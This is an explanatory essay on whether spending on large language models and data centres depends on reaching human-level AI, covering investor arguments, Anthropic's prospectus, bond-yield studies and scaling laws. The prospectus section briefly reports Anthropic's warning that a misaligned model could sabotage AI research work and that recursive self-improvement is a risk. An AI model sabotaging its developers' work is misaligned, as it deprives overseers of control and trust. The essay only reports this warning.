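# Does investment in large language models depend on reaching human-level AI?

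## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out longer tasks. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investors have committed trillions of dollars to the companies that build such models and to the data centres, buildings full of specialised computers, that run them. So far, customers pay much less to use the models than investors are spending on them. Some critics say this gap can close only if the technology becomes human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people do.

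The best-known form of this claim comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. In October 2025 he wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments" that companies were proposing for the next ten years. Companies were discussing data centres that would need 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. Cahn compared these plans with annual revenue at the time, which was a little over $12 billion for ChatGPT and over $5 billion for Anthropic. The post does not calculate how much the new data centres would have to earn, though he had published such calculations before. Its central step is to infer the companies' motive from the scale of their plans. At this scale, he wrote, AGI is "the only objective that can explain this strategy".

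He was referring to Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers. He exempted Microsoft and Amazon because he thought they were pursuing adoption, meaning selling existing models to more customers. Later articles repeated his sentence without this exemption. Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, a *Guardian* article of January 2026, used it as evidence that tech companies in general must now deliver AGI, and wrote of the "AGI ambitions" of Microsoft and Amazon too. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, written for the website Futurism, also applied it to tech companies in general.

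Cahn has also changed his mind about one of his premises. In October 2025 he thought that progress in new models had "tapered off". By July 2026 he saw a clearer path to earning the money back, thanks to AI that writes software (Cahn, 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question*), and on 30 November he reported that capabilities were "jumping upwards" (Cahn, 2026, *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*). Yet he still calls the spending on data centres unsustainable, which is a good reason to treat whether the spending is sustainable and whether the technology is improving as separate questions.

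### Who pays whom

Take a law firm that subscribes to Claude. It pays Anthropic, a model developer, meaning a company that trains the most advanced language models. Anthropic pays a cloud company for the computers on which Claude runs. That may be a hyperscaler, one of the giants such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) or Meta that build most of the data centres, or it may be a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave. The cloud company, in turn, has bought its chips, mostly from Nvidia. In short:

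customers → model developers → hyperscalers and smaller data-centre companies → chip makers

The cloud company had to buy the chips and build the data centre before the law firm paid anything, so somebody had to advance the money. Venture-capital funds and other outside investors buy shares in the model developers, shareholders own the hyperscalers and Nvidia, and lenders finance much of what the smaller data-centre companies build. Hyperscalers long funded their own spending from the profits of older businesses, and in January 2026 Milmo still described those profits as a cushion for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by October the five biggest technology companies were spending more than their operations brought in.

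Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In the same quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment, by Fitzgerald's count (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the three months to 25 October, a little over half of it from hyperscalers (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

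These figures are only a rough guide. Anthropic is only one developer, hyperscalers sell AI services of their own, and part of their spending has nothing to do with language models. The revenues along the chain can't be added together either, because the same dollar is counted at each link. Some money also returns to the company it came from, as when Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough, and it explains a worry that Cahn, in *AI in 2026*, noticed among suppliers in December 2025. Their own customers were ordering more than ever, but the finances of "the customer's customer" looked weaker than the suppliers would have liked.

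### The measures

The $210 billion is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets it will use for years, rather than on wages or electricity. A company recovers capex slowly, if at all, which is why much of the argument is about the future.

Training is the computing that creates a language model, and inference is the computing that answers its users. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, in the expectation that they will be more capable. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), estimates that training a leading model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and that inference must come to at least twice as much, about $10 billion, before the developer recovers that outlay. Dong Jing (董静) reported the remark in *顶尖风投a16z* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It is an investor's rule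 of thumb, not a substitute for accounts, but it shows that inference has to pay for training.

Developers often quote run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), which relies on an unnamed source, Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscription sales by 12, then adds the two. If a developer sold $3 billion of usage in 28 days and $1 billion of subscriptions in a month, its run rate would be $39 billion plus $12 billion, or $51 billion. The developer may have earned far less than that over the past year, and it will earn that much over the next year only if sales hold up. Run rate gives a fairer picture of a fast-growing company than last year's revenue does, but an unusually good month of usage can inflate it.

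A valuation is the price of a whole company, worked out from the price of some of its shares. In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Investors paid $65 billion for some of the shares, and $965 billion is what all the shares would be worth at the same price. A valuation can therefore fall by hundreds of billions of dollars without anyone having spent that sum, whereas money spent on a data centre stays spent whatever happens to share prices.

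### Three readings of one claim

People who say that AI investment "depends on AGI" may have any of three conditions in mind, and these differ greatly in how capable the technology must be. Here, an investment pays off if investors recover their money plus the return they could have expected elsewhere at similar risk.

| Reading | The investment pays off only if ... | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
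| Strong | human-level AI arrives | Investors earn that return while AI still cannot do much of the intellectual work people do |
| Middle | models keep improving markedly as companies spend more | Improvement stalls for years and investors earn that return anyway |
| Weak | models of roughly present ability come into much wider paid use | Investors earn that return although paid use hardly spreads |

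On the strong reading, investors will profit only if human-level AI is reached, which makes it necessary for a profit but not sufficient. If human-level AI arrived and competition then drove its price down to the cost of electricity and chips, investors could lose heavily and the strong reading could still be true. A failure to reach human-level AI would not confirm the strong reading either, because investors might still make a profit.

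Most people who defend the spending because the models are useful for ordinary purposes believe more than the weak reading asserts. They also think that wider paid use would be enough to make the investment pay off. That belief would be wrong if businesses everywhere came to pay for models like today's and investors still lost money.

The strong reading also has a problem, because its meaning changes with the definition of AGI. Milmo describes AGI as systems with human levels of intelligence across an array of tasks, able to replace people in white-collar jobs such as accountancy and law. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Goldman Sachs that AGI is the point at which AI can take on "the majority of the value-added human work in the world". Her definition includes economic value, so AGI that meets it is almost bound to be worth a fortune to somebody.

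Sequoia has published conflicting accounts of when AGI arrives. In December 2025 Cahn wrote on the firm's website that the new consensus put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest. In January 2026 Sequoia Capital (2026) declared in a post titled *2026: This is AGI* that "AGI is here, now" and gave coding agents, programs that carry out long programming tasks on their own, as the first example. Beliūnas (2026), in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*, reports that another partner, Pat Grady, later dated the arrival to November 2025. If Grady's standard is right, AGI arrived about a month after Cahn made it the condition for justifying the investments, and the strong reading no longer bears on whether they will pay off. It does so only if AGI is defined more demandingly, for example as "nearly all intellectual work".

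It also matters whose investment is meant. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, and the buyer bears the risk that the chip will sit idle. A developer might prosper by renting computers cheaply from a data-centre owner who overbuilt. A partner at Sequoia can therefore condemn the spending on data centres without contradicting the firm's decision to help lead the round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In August 2026 Sequoia also committed $10 billion, the largest bet in its history, to AI and to domestic manufacturing, defence and energy, according to Dina (2026), in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*. The firm does, however, have an interest in money going to the companies it backs.

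### Arguments that miss each other

Bryan McMahon, a critic writing in *The American Prospect* in September 2025, holds the strong reading. He argued that nobody would spend an additional trillion dollars a year on capex "without AGI-sized returns". The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Milmo quotes on the other side, says that "you don't have to believe in AGI" to think generative AI is a big thing, because it will change advertising, search, software and social networks. The two positions are compatible, since McMahon grants that language models are useful and here to stay, and that the productivity gains are real. He denies that usefulness on that scale can cover the spending, which Evans does not calculate, at least in the remarks Milmo quotes.

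Evans compares AI investment with oil and gas extraction, which runs at about $600 billion a year, to argue that the AI figures are large but not impossible. This shows that the world can afford such spending, but not that the spending will earn a return. Landymore makes roughly this point, noting that oil and gas underpin modern society and asking whether chatbots can come close to doing the same. The comparison is also out of date, since Fitzgerald puts the 2026 capital spending plans of just four companies at $720 billion to $740 billion.

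The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, warned of a possible financial crash on the grounds that many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue "fairly regularly at the current pace". This is the middle reading, because a stall would hurt those investors even if none of them had ever thought about AGI. His warning is easy to use as support for the strong reading, and Milmo's article comes close to doing so. Bengio also considers a stall unlikely, which people often leave out when they cite him as a pessimist.

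Other critics treat the two readings as one. An article in Tech Policy Press attributes the valuations of AI companies to the notion that models "will continue scaling and eventually yield AGI". But models might keep getting better and more profitable for a decade and still fall short of human-level AI. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Milmo that scaling up present systems may be like "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made similar arguments for years. Even if they are right, investors are in trouble only if their returns depend on reaching human-level AI, which the strong reading has to establish.

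### Unproven bets and overpriced shares

Betting on human-level AI can be reasonable even though nobody has proved that it will arrive soon enough for investors to profit. Venture capitalists largely make bets that will probably fail, and they accept this because the occasional success repays many losses.

A little algebra makes the point exact. Let a building programme cost C. Let it be worth V if human-level AI arrives and S if it does not, with all three amounts in today's money, and let p be the probability that it arrives. On average the investor breaks even when pV + (1 − p)S = C, so the lowest probability at which the bet is fair is

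p = (C − S) / (V − S).

In a hypothetical case, an investment costs $1 trillion (C) and returns $5 trillion with human-level AI and nothing without it (S). It breaks even on average if the probability of human-level AI is 20%. If ordinary adoption would return $600 billion even without human-level AI, the required probability drops to about 9%. If ordinary adoption would return the whole $1 trillion, the investor doesn't need human-level AI to break even. The strong reading means only that S is smaller than C, which can be true even when the investment is sensible.

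By the same algebra, spending on data centres can rise because investors expect more from ordinary adoption, even if their view of AGI hasn't changed. This is a weakness in Cahn's essay, where he imagined inferring a "market-implied" probability of AGI from total spending. He thought this probability was rising while the one scientists would give was falling. His own account of 2026 fits the ordinary-adoption explanation better than his earlier one, because he attributes that year's acceleration in capex to agents that can work through long tasks.

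Some investors admit that they do not know what they are buying. Long Yue (龙玥) reports in *知名风投a16z* that Casado admitted he had failed to foresee how much money developers could spend on models while scaling kept working. Casado also said he could not tell what a model that cost $20 billion was able to do. He has stopped trying to predict where improvement ends and is betting on the middle reading. Whether that bet is prudent depends on what else the investor owns. illuminem, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the AGI bet as venture-capital logic with far less diversification. A fund with a hundred unrelated start-ups can survive ninety failures, but an investor who holds developers, hyperscalers and chip makers is closer to making a single bet. A lender who financed a data centre gets interest at best, however well the AI turns out, so a small chance of enormous success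 is worth little to him.

People who pay too much for a share in a technology can be ruined even if it does everything its makers promised. Companies that built fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s were right that the internet would need their cables, but McMahon recalls that two of the three largest went out of business when the dot-com boom ended. Cahn thinks something similar is happening now. In his post of 30 November 2026, he said AI shares were "nosediving" even though the technology had never been stronger, and complained that investors had treated capital spending and AI as the same thing. He invests in young AI companies himself and would like buyers to distinguish between the two.

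Casado rejects the parallel with fibre. In a conversation that Dong reports, he says that much of the old cable was speculative and lay unused, whereas buyers today reserve practically every AI chip before it exists. This difference counts against the idea that chip makers are making chips without buyers. But these buyers are usually cloud companies or developers, often spending investors' money, so their orders are evidence of what they expect their own customers to pay for later.

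## What companies and investors show that they believe

Chip orders show how much computing power companies expect to sell, but not what they think the technology will become. Executives state their beliefs about its future in prospectuses, speeches and calls with shareholders, usually to people they want to invest. Interest rates on government bonds depend on what people do with their own money, but inferring those people's beliefs from the rates requires some economic theory.

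### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026), the company calls "the diffusion of AI through the global economy", meaning its adoption by more people and firms, one of the largest opportunities in history. An investor could accept this argument without expecting AI to reach human level.

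Anthropic sounds different in its S-1 filing's section on risks, which fills about 94 of some 300 pages. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company says increasingly autonomous systems might do harm at scale with no human involved, and it doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage. These warnings suggest that Anthropic takes very powerful AI seriously, but they don't commit it to a date for when such AI will arrive.

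Anthropic also describes using AI to build AI. In a warning that Nolan quotes, it says its models already produce much of its software, a share that is growing, and are taking over more of its research, including safety research. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, six of the filing's nine safety warnings concern AI itself, and one danger listed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

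Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and read the filing closely, concludes that closing this loop is Anthropic's core business plan. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The passages Nolan quotes support part of this, since they show that AI already does much of the company's programming and some of its research. But they come from the warnings, where Anthropic is explaining how a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, could sabotage that work, not how the company plans to make money. A warning about rivals wouldn't settle the matter either, because companies routinely warn that they will lose business if they fall behind. "Core business plan" is therefore best taken as Mowshowitz's interpretation. It's plausible, because a company that sells access to its latest model has a strong reason to automate the making of the next.

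Even if he is right, the plan is not quite a bet on human-level AI, because a system could be very good at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results, and still be poor at running a clinic or arguing a case in court. An investor who believes in the loop expects models to keep improving, which is the middle reading's condition, and to do much of the improving themselves.

Buyers of the shares may believe none of this. Anthropic wrote the prospectus partly to sell shares, which encourages grand statements of opportunity. It also wrote it partly to protect itself if buyers later sue, which encourages it to list every conceivable danger, because a company that has warned of a loss is harder to blame for it. Anthropic therefore risks little by including a sentence about extinction. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator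 has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

Readers disagree about how alarming the document is. Nolan calls its warnings perhaps the wildest any company has given before going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both could be right, because the warnings could be extreme for a company going public and still be mild compared with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

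People also buy shares for reasons unrelated to the prospectus. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, and a trader may plan to sell within the week. Buying Anthropic's shares isn't a vote for its mission either, because the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

### Stated aims and stated reasons for spending

SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, claimed a market of about $26 trillion in its prospectus, nearly as much as the American economy produces in a year. The figure is an estimate of what all possible customers might spend, not a forecast of SpaceX's sales. Still, it is hard to see how customers could spend that much unless AI took over much of the work that people are now paid to do, which would be close to AGI whether or not SpaceX uses that term.

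*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both say their mission is to build artificial general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in July 2025, announcing that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. A mission attracts staff and investors whether or not the people who wrote it expect to fulfil it soon.

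Contracts are better evidence of what companies believe, because the parties negotiate them with money at stake. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer for years, and under their early terms its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Under the version they announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived, while Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI was confirmed. Both companies evidently thought AGI was possible enough to negotiate over, though that doesn't mean they thought it likely. What the terms show also depends on how AGI is defined. The Information reported in December 2024 that an earlier agreement had tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Like the definition that OpenAI's finance chief gave, this makes the financial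 payoff part of what AGI means.

Hyperscaler executives have mostly cited customer demand as their reason for investing. On shareholder calls in October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand exceeded supply and would continue to until at least mid-2026, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told shareholders in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. None of these reasons requires human-level AI, though Pichai's fits almost any belief about the future, including a belief that human-level AI is coming.

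Zuckerberg, the executive who talks most openly about superintelligence, is the exception. In the same round of calls in October 2025, he argued for building early so that Meta would be ready if superintelligence came soon. If it took longer, he said, Meta could use the spare computers in its existing business, or pause building until it needed more. He was telling shareholders that the investment does not depend on superintelligence or, in the algebra of the previous section, that S, its value without human-level AI, is not far below its cost C.

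When a company says it is short of capacity, that is better evidence than its stated mission, because shareholders can check a few months later whether the sales came in. However, a shortage is evidence only of demand at present prices.

### Why belief in explosive growth should raise interest rates

In a blog post that they later turned into an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, to infer what investors believe, rather than using the shares of AI companies. The American government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield on a TIPS, the annual return to somebody who holds it until it is repaid, is close to a real interest rate.

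If people were convinced that they would be many times richer in twenty years, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future wealth, which would push up real interest rates. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone within twenty years, because they would see little point in saving. Investors who foresaw either outcome should therefore demand high real rates on long-term bonds.

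Economists summarise this reasoning in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the annual real interest rate, ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth rate they expect in consumption per person. The discount rate ρ includes both impatience and the annual chance of dying. γ (gamma) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and rises later. If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds one percentage point to the real interest rate. Chow and colleagues cite estimates of γ from about 0.5 to 5.

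If ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3% when people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 1% + 10% = 11% when they expect 10%. With γ = 2, the same change in expectations would raise the rate from 5% to 21%, and with γ = 0.5, from 2% to 6%. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in ten years costs about $74 when the real rate is 3% and about $35 when it is 11%, so the bond would lose more than half its value. Anyone who foresaw the change before other investors could make a lot of money by betting against such bonds.

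Fear of extinction raises the real interest rate by raising ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Amodei gives no period for his estimate, but if investors shared it and spread the risk evenly over twenty years, a 10% chance of extinction would add about half a percentage point to the real rate, and a 25% chance would add about 1.4 points.

Real rates have been far below 11%. The 30-year American real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, shortly before Chow and colleagues wrote the post, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. They defined transformative AI as technology that would either raise world economic growth above 30% a year or wipe out humanity. If the investors were wrong, there was at least $1 trillion to be made in the market for American government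 bonds alone.

By the end of 2025 the 30-year real rate had risen to roughly 2.5%. With γ = 1, a rise of about one point would match one extra point of expected growth, far short of explosive growth. The rise may also have nothing to do with AI, since heavy government borrowing raises real rates too. Company borrowing to build data centres has the same effect, whatever the companies expect the data centres to produce.

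### How much a low rate rules out

The rule is simple enough that economists have found several ways around it. It assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate, and under one standard assumption about the uncertainty the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v,

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread. With γ = 2 and a standard deviation (the square root of v) of ten percentage points, the last term takes two points off the rate. Expected growth could then rise by a full point without moving the rate at all.

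Chow and colleagues concede that growth would not make people feel richer in the way the rule requires if people care only about how much they have compared with others, or if AI keeps producing new things worth wanting. In both cases, people with far higher incomes would still value an extra dollar, so they would still save. A fear of extinction would raise interest rates even then.

Another objection comes from a reply to the original post, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. The reply argues that an investor who expects AI soon gains little from a bet that pays when she is dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters. She might spend more now instead, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same before interest rates moved. This objection is strong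 against a bet that pays only when the AI arrives, but weaker against a bet that other investors will change their minds, which pays as soon as they do, perhaps years earlier.

Low rates are also compatible with a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that consumption will grow by 10% a year for the next thirty years, and a 90% chance that it will go on growing by 2%. It is tempting to average the growth rates, get 2.8%, and expect a real rate of 3.8%. But investors price a bond by what its payout will be worth to them, and money is worth little to people who are already rich. The correct calculation, with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% as before, averages those values:

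e^(−30r) = e^(−30 × 0.01) × [0.9 × e^(−30 × 0.02) + 0.1 × e^(−30 × 0.10)]

This gives a real rate of about 3.3%, compared with the 3% that investors would demand if there were no chance of a boom. Even if the payout would be worthless in a boom, a 10% chance of one can lower the bond's price by at most a tenth, which is very little per year over thirty years. A 20% chance would raise the rate only to about 3.7%.

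A bet on human-level AI can be worth making at odds like these. In the previous section's hypothetical case, a $1 trillion investment broke even on average when the probability of human-level AI was somewhere between 9% and 20%. So although bond prices can show that investors as a whole don't confidently expect explosive growth, they can't show that investors consider it too unlikely to justify the spending on data centres.

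Human-level AI might arrive without being transformative. It might raise economic growth to 4% rather than 30%, because factories, permits and habits change slowly. Investors in AI could do very well in that case, and bond yields would hardly change.

### Bond yields around new models

The level of real rates depends on many things besides AI, so the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), studied changes in rates around AI model releases. They reasoned that if investors think AI might transform the economy, news about AI should move even the prices of government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI companies. The first version covered 17 model releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

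For each release, they tracked yields on ordinary government bonds and on TIPS from 30 trading days before (about six weeks) to 30 trading days after, and they also tried a shorter window of 15 days on either side. Yields fell, and at some maturities the average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is large for a market of this size. The decline lasted for weeks. Much of it came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outsiders sometimes get to try a model early.

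Bond yields move all the time, so the two economists tested how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured the change in yields around each set. After correcting for having tested many bonds at once, they found that the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4% with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is suggestive, but not overwhelming.

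The evidence is stronger when good news is separated from bad. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the predicted date of a general AI system on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, moved closer or further away around each release. It moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, and the first test gave probabilities of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer. Yields did not change significantly around the 13.

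Removing any single release leaves the result's direction and rough size unchanged, but removing two or three particular ones can make it statistically insignificant. The releases are also close together, with 16 of the 30 in 2025, so every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of a release. The economists separate the overlapping effects statistically, but this works fully only if every release affects yields in the same way. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia's share price reacted systematically, which is odd if the releases were important enough to change people's view of the whole economy. One possible explanation is that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the effects on share prices can cancel out.

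### Why yields might fall on good news

By the Ramsey rule, news of faster AI progress should have pushed yields up, but they fell. Taken literally, the fall means each release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or by nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, each release lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find these numbers surprisingly large.

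The extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices changed at long maturities.

The other explanations depend on who gains from AI. Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled an economy where the gains go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets. Others see their wages under threat and save what they can in safe bonds, which drives yields down. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour could raise growth from 2% to 11% in this model while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that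 expecting such AI could raise interest rates before it arrived. The predicted effect on rates seems to depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about the distribution of wealth.

Ricardo Caballero, an economist whose work Andrews and Farboodi discuss, also explains low interest rates by the behavior of the rich, but through a different mechanism. Wealthy households save a large share of what they gain, so if an AI boom makes them wealthier, some of their extra savings go into government bonds and yields fall. In his model, nobody has to expect hard times for this to happen, and the low rates help keep AI shares expensive and investment high.

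Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields need not count against optimism about AI. They say faster growth would raise tax revenue and make it easier for the American government to pay its debts. Its bonds would then be safer, so investors would accept lower yields. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

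Anyone can download and run an open model, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and charges for access. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones. That would fit the idea that the distribution of AI's gains matters, because open models spread them more widely, but the difference could also be chance, since it rests on a small number of releases.

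None of these accounts readily explains why yields did not rise when progress disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the progress was not really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, forecasters have kept the probability above 95% since the autumn of 2023. It barely moved around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date on the other question. However, Metaculus forecasters are not investing their savings when they answer, and most bond buyers have never seen the question.

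Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors as a whole take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Their conclusion is about the strongest the evidence supports, and may be slightly too strong, because news of an ordinary boost to productivity could also move bond yields. The investors who set those yields include pension funds, foreign central banks and cautious savers. Few of them decide whether to build data centres, and the people who do may hold quite different beliefs.

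## How extra computing power turns into better models

Since 2020, researchers have been able to calculate in advance how much better a language model will predict text if its developer trains it with more computing power. This gives the people who build data centres an unusually precise reason to expect some benefit from their spending. But researchers have no such formula for how useful the model will be, and much of the improvement since late 2024 has come from other methods.

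### The scaling laws

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 50%, the error on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the model gave it 5%, the error is 3.0. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is its average error over a large body of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

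In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, training data and computing power grow. This kind of relationship is called a scaling law. They concluded from it that a developer with ten times the computing power should give the model 5.5 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

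That advice was wrong, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. It traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training adjusts the parameters. The 2020 team had used one long schedule for every run and read off losses partway through. That made short runs look worse than they were and biased the advice towards larger models. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team used the same computing budget as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule was worth between 1.75 and 4 times as much computing power, without requiring any more chips.

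The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can foresee every word a person will write. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These values imply that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, since its penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla.

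### What ten times the computing power buys

Only the two penalties can shrink, and together they make up the reducible error. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computing budget is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a 1% larger model must make do with about 1% less text. The first penalty then falls by α% of itself and the second rises by β% of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel:

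αA/N^α = βB/D^β

As the budget grows, then, the two penalties must stay in the same ratio, which means they shrink at the same rate. This happens when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either into its own penalty gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, and 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the remaining reducible error by about 30%.

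In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table compares the two fits, starting from Gopher's computing budget of about 6 × 10^23 operations and assuming the best split between model size and training data.

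| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible error from ten times the computing power | 30% | 34% |
| Computing power needed to halve reducible error | about 90 times | about 50 times |
| Loss at Gopher's budget | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times that budget | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The correction is mixed news for anyone paying for chips. Reducible error falls faster, but there is less of it because more of the loss is unavoidable. The first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.07 on the 2022 fit and by only 0.05 on the corrected fit. Both reductions are small. On the 2022 fit, the loss falls from 1.93 to 1.86, which raises the typical probability the model gives to the right token from about 14.5% to 15.6%.

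### Better prediction and useful ability

Whether a gain of one percentage point is worth ten times the money depends on what the gain lets the model do. The formula has no term for that, for revenue or for human-level AI.

OpenAI's own figures show that loss and ability can be only loosely connected. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict. Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.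 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

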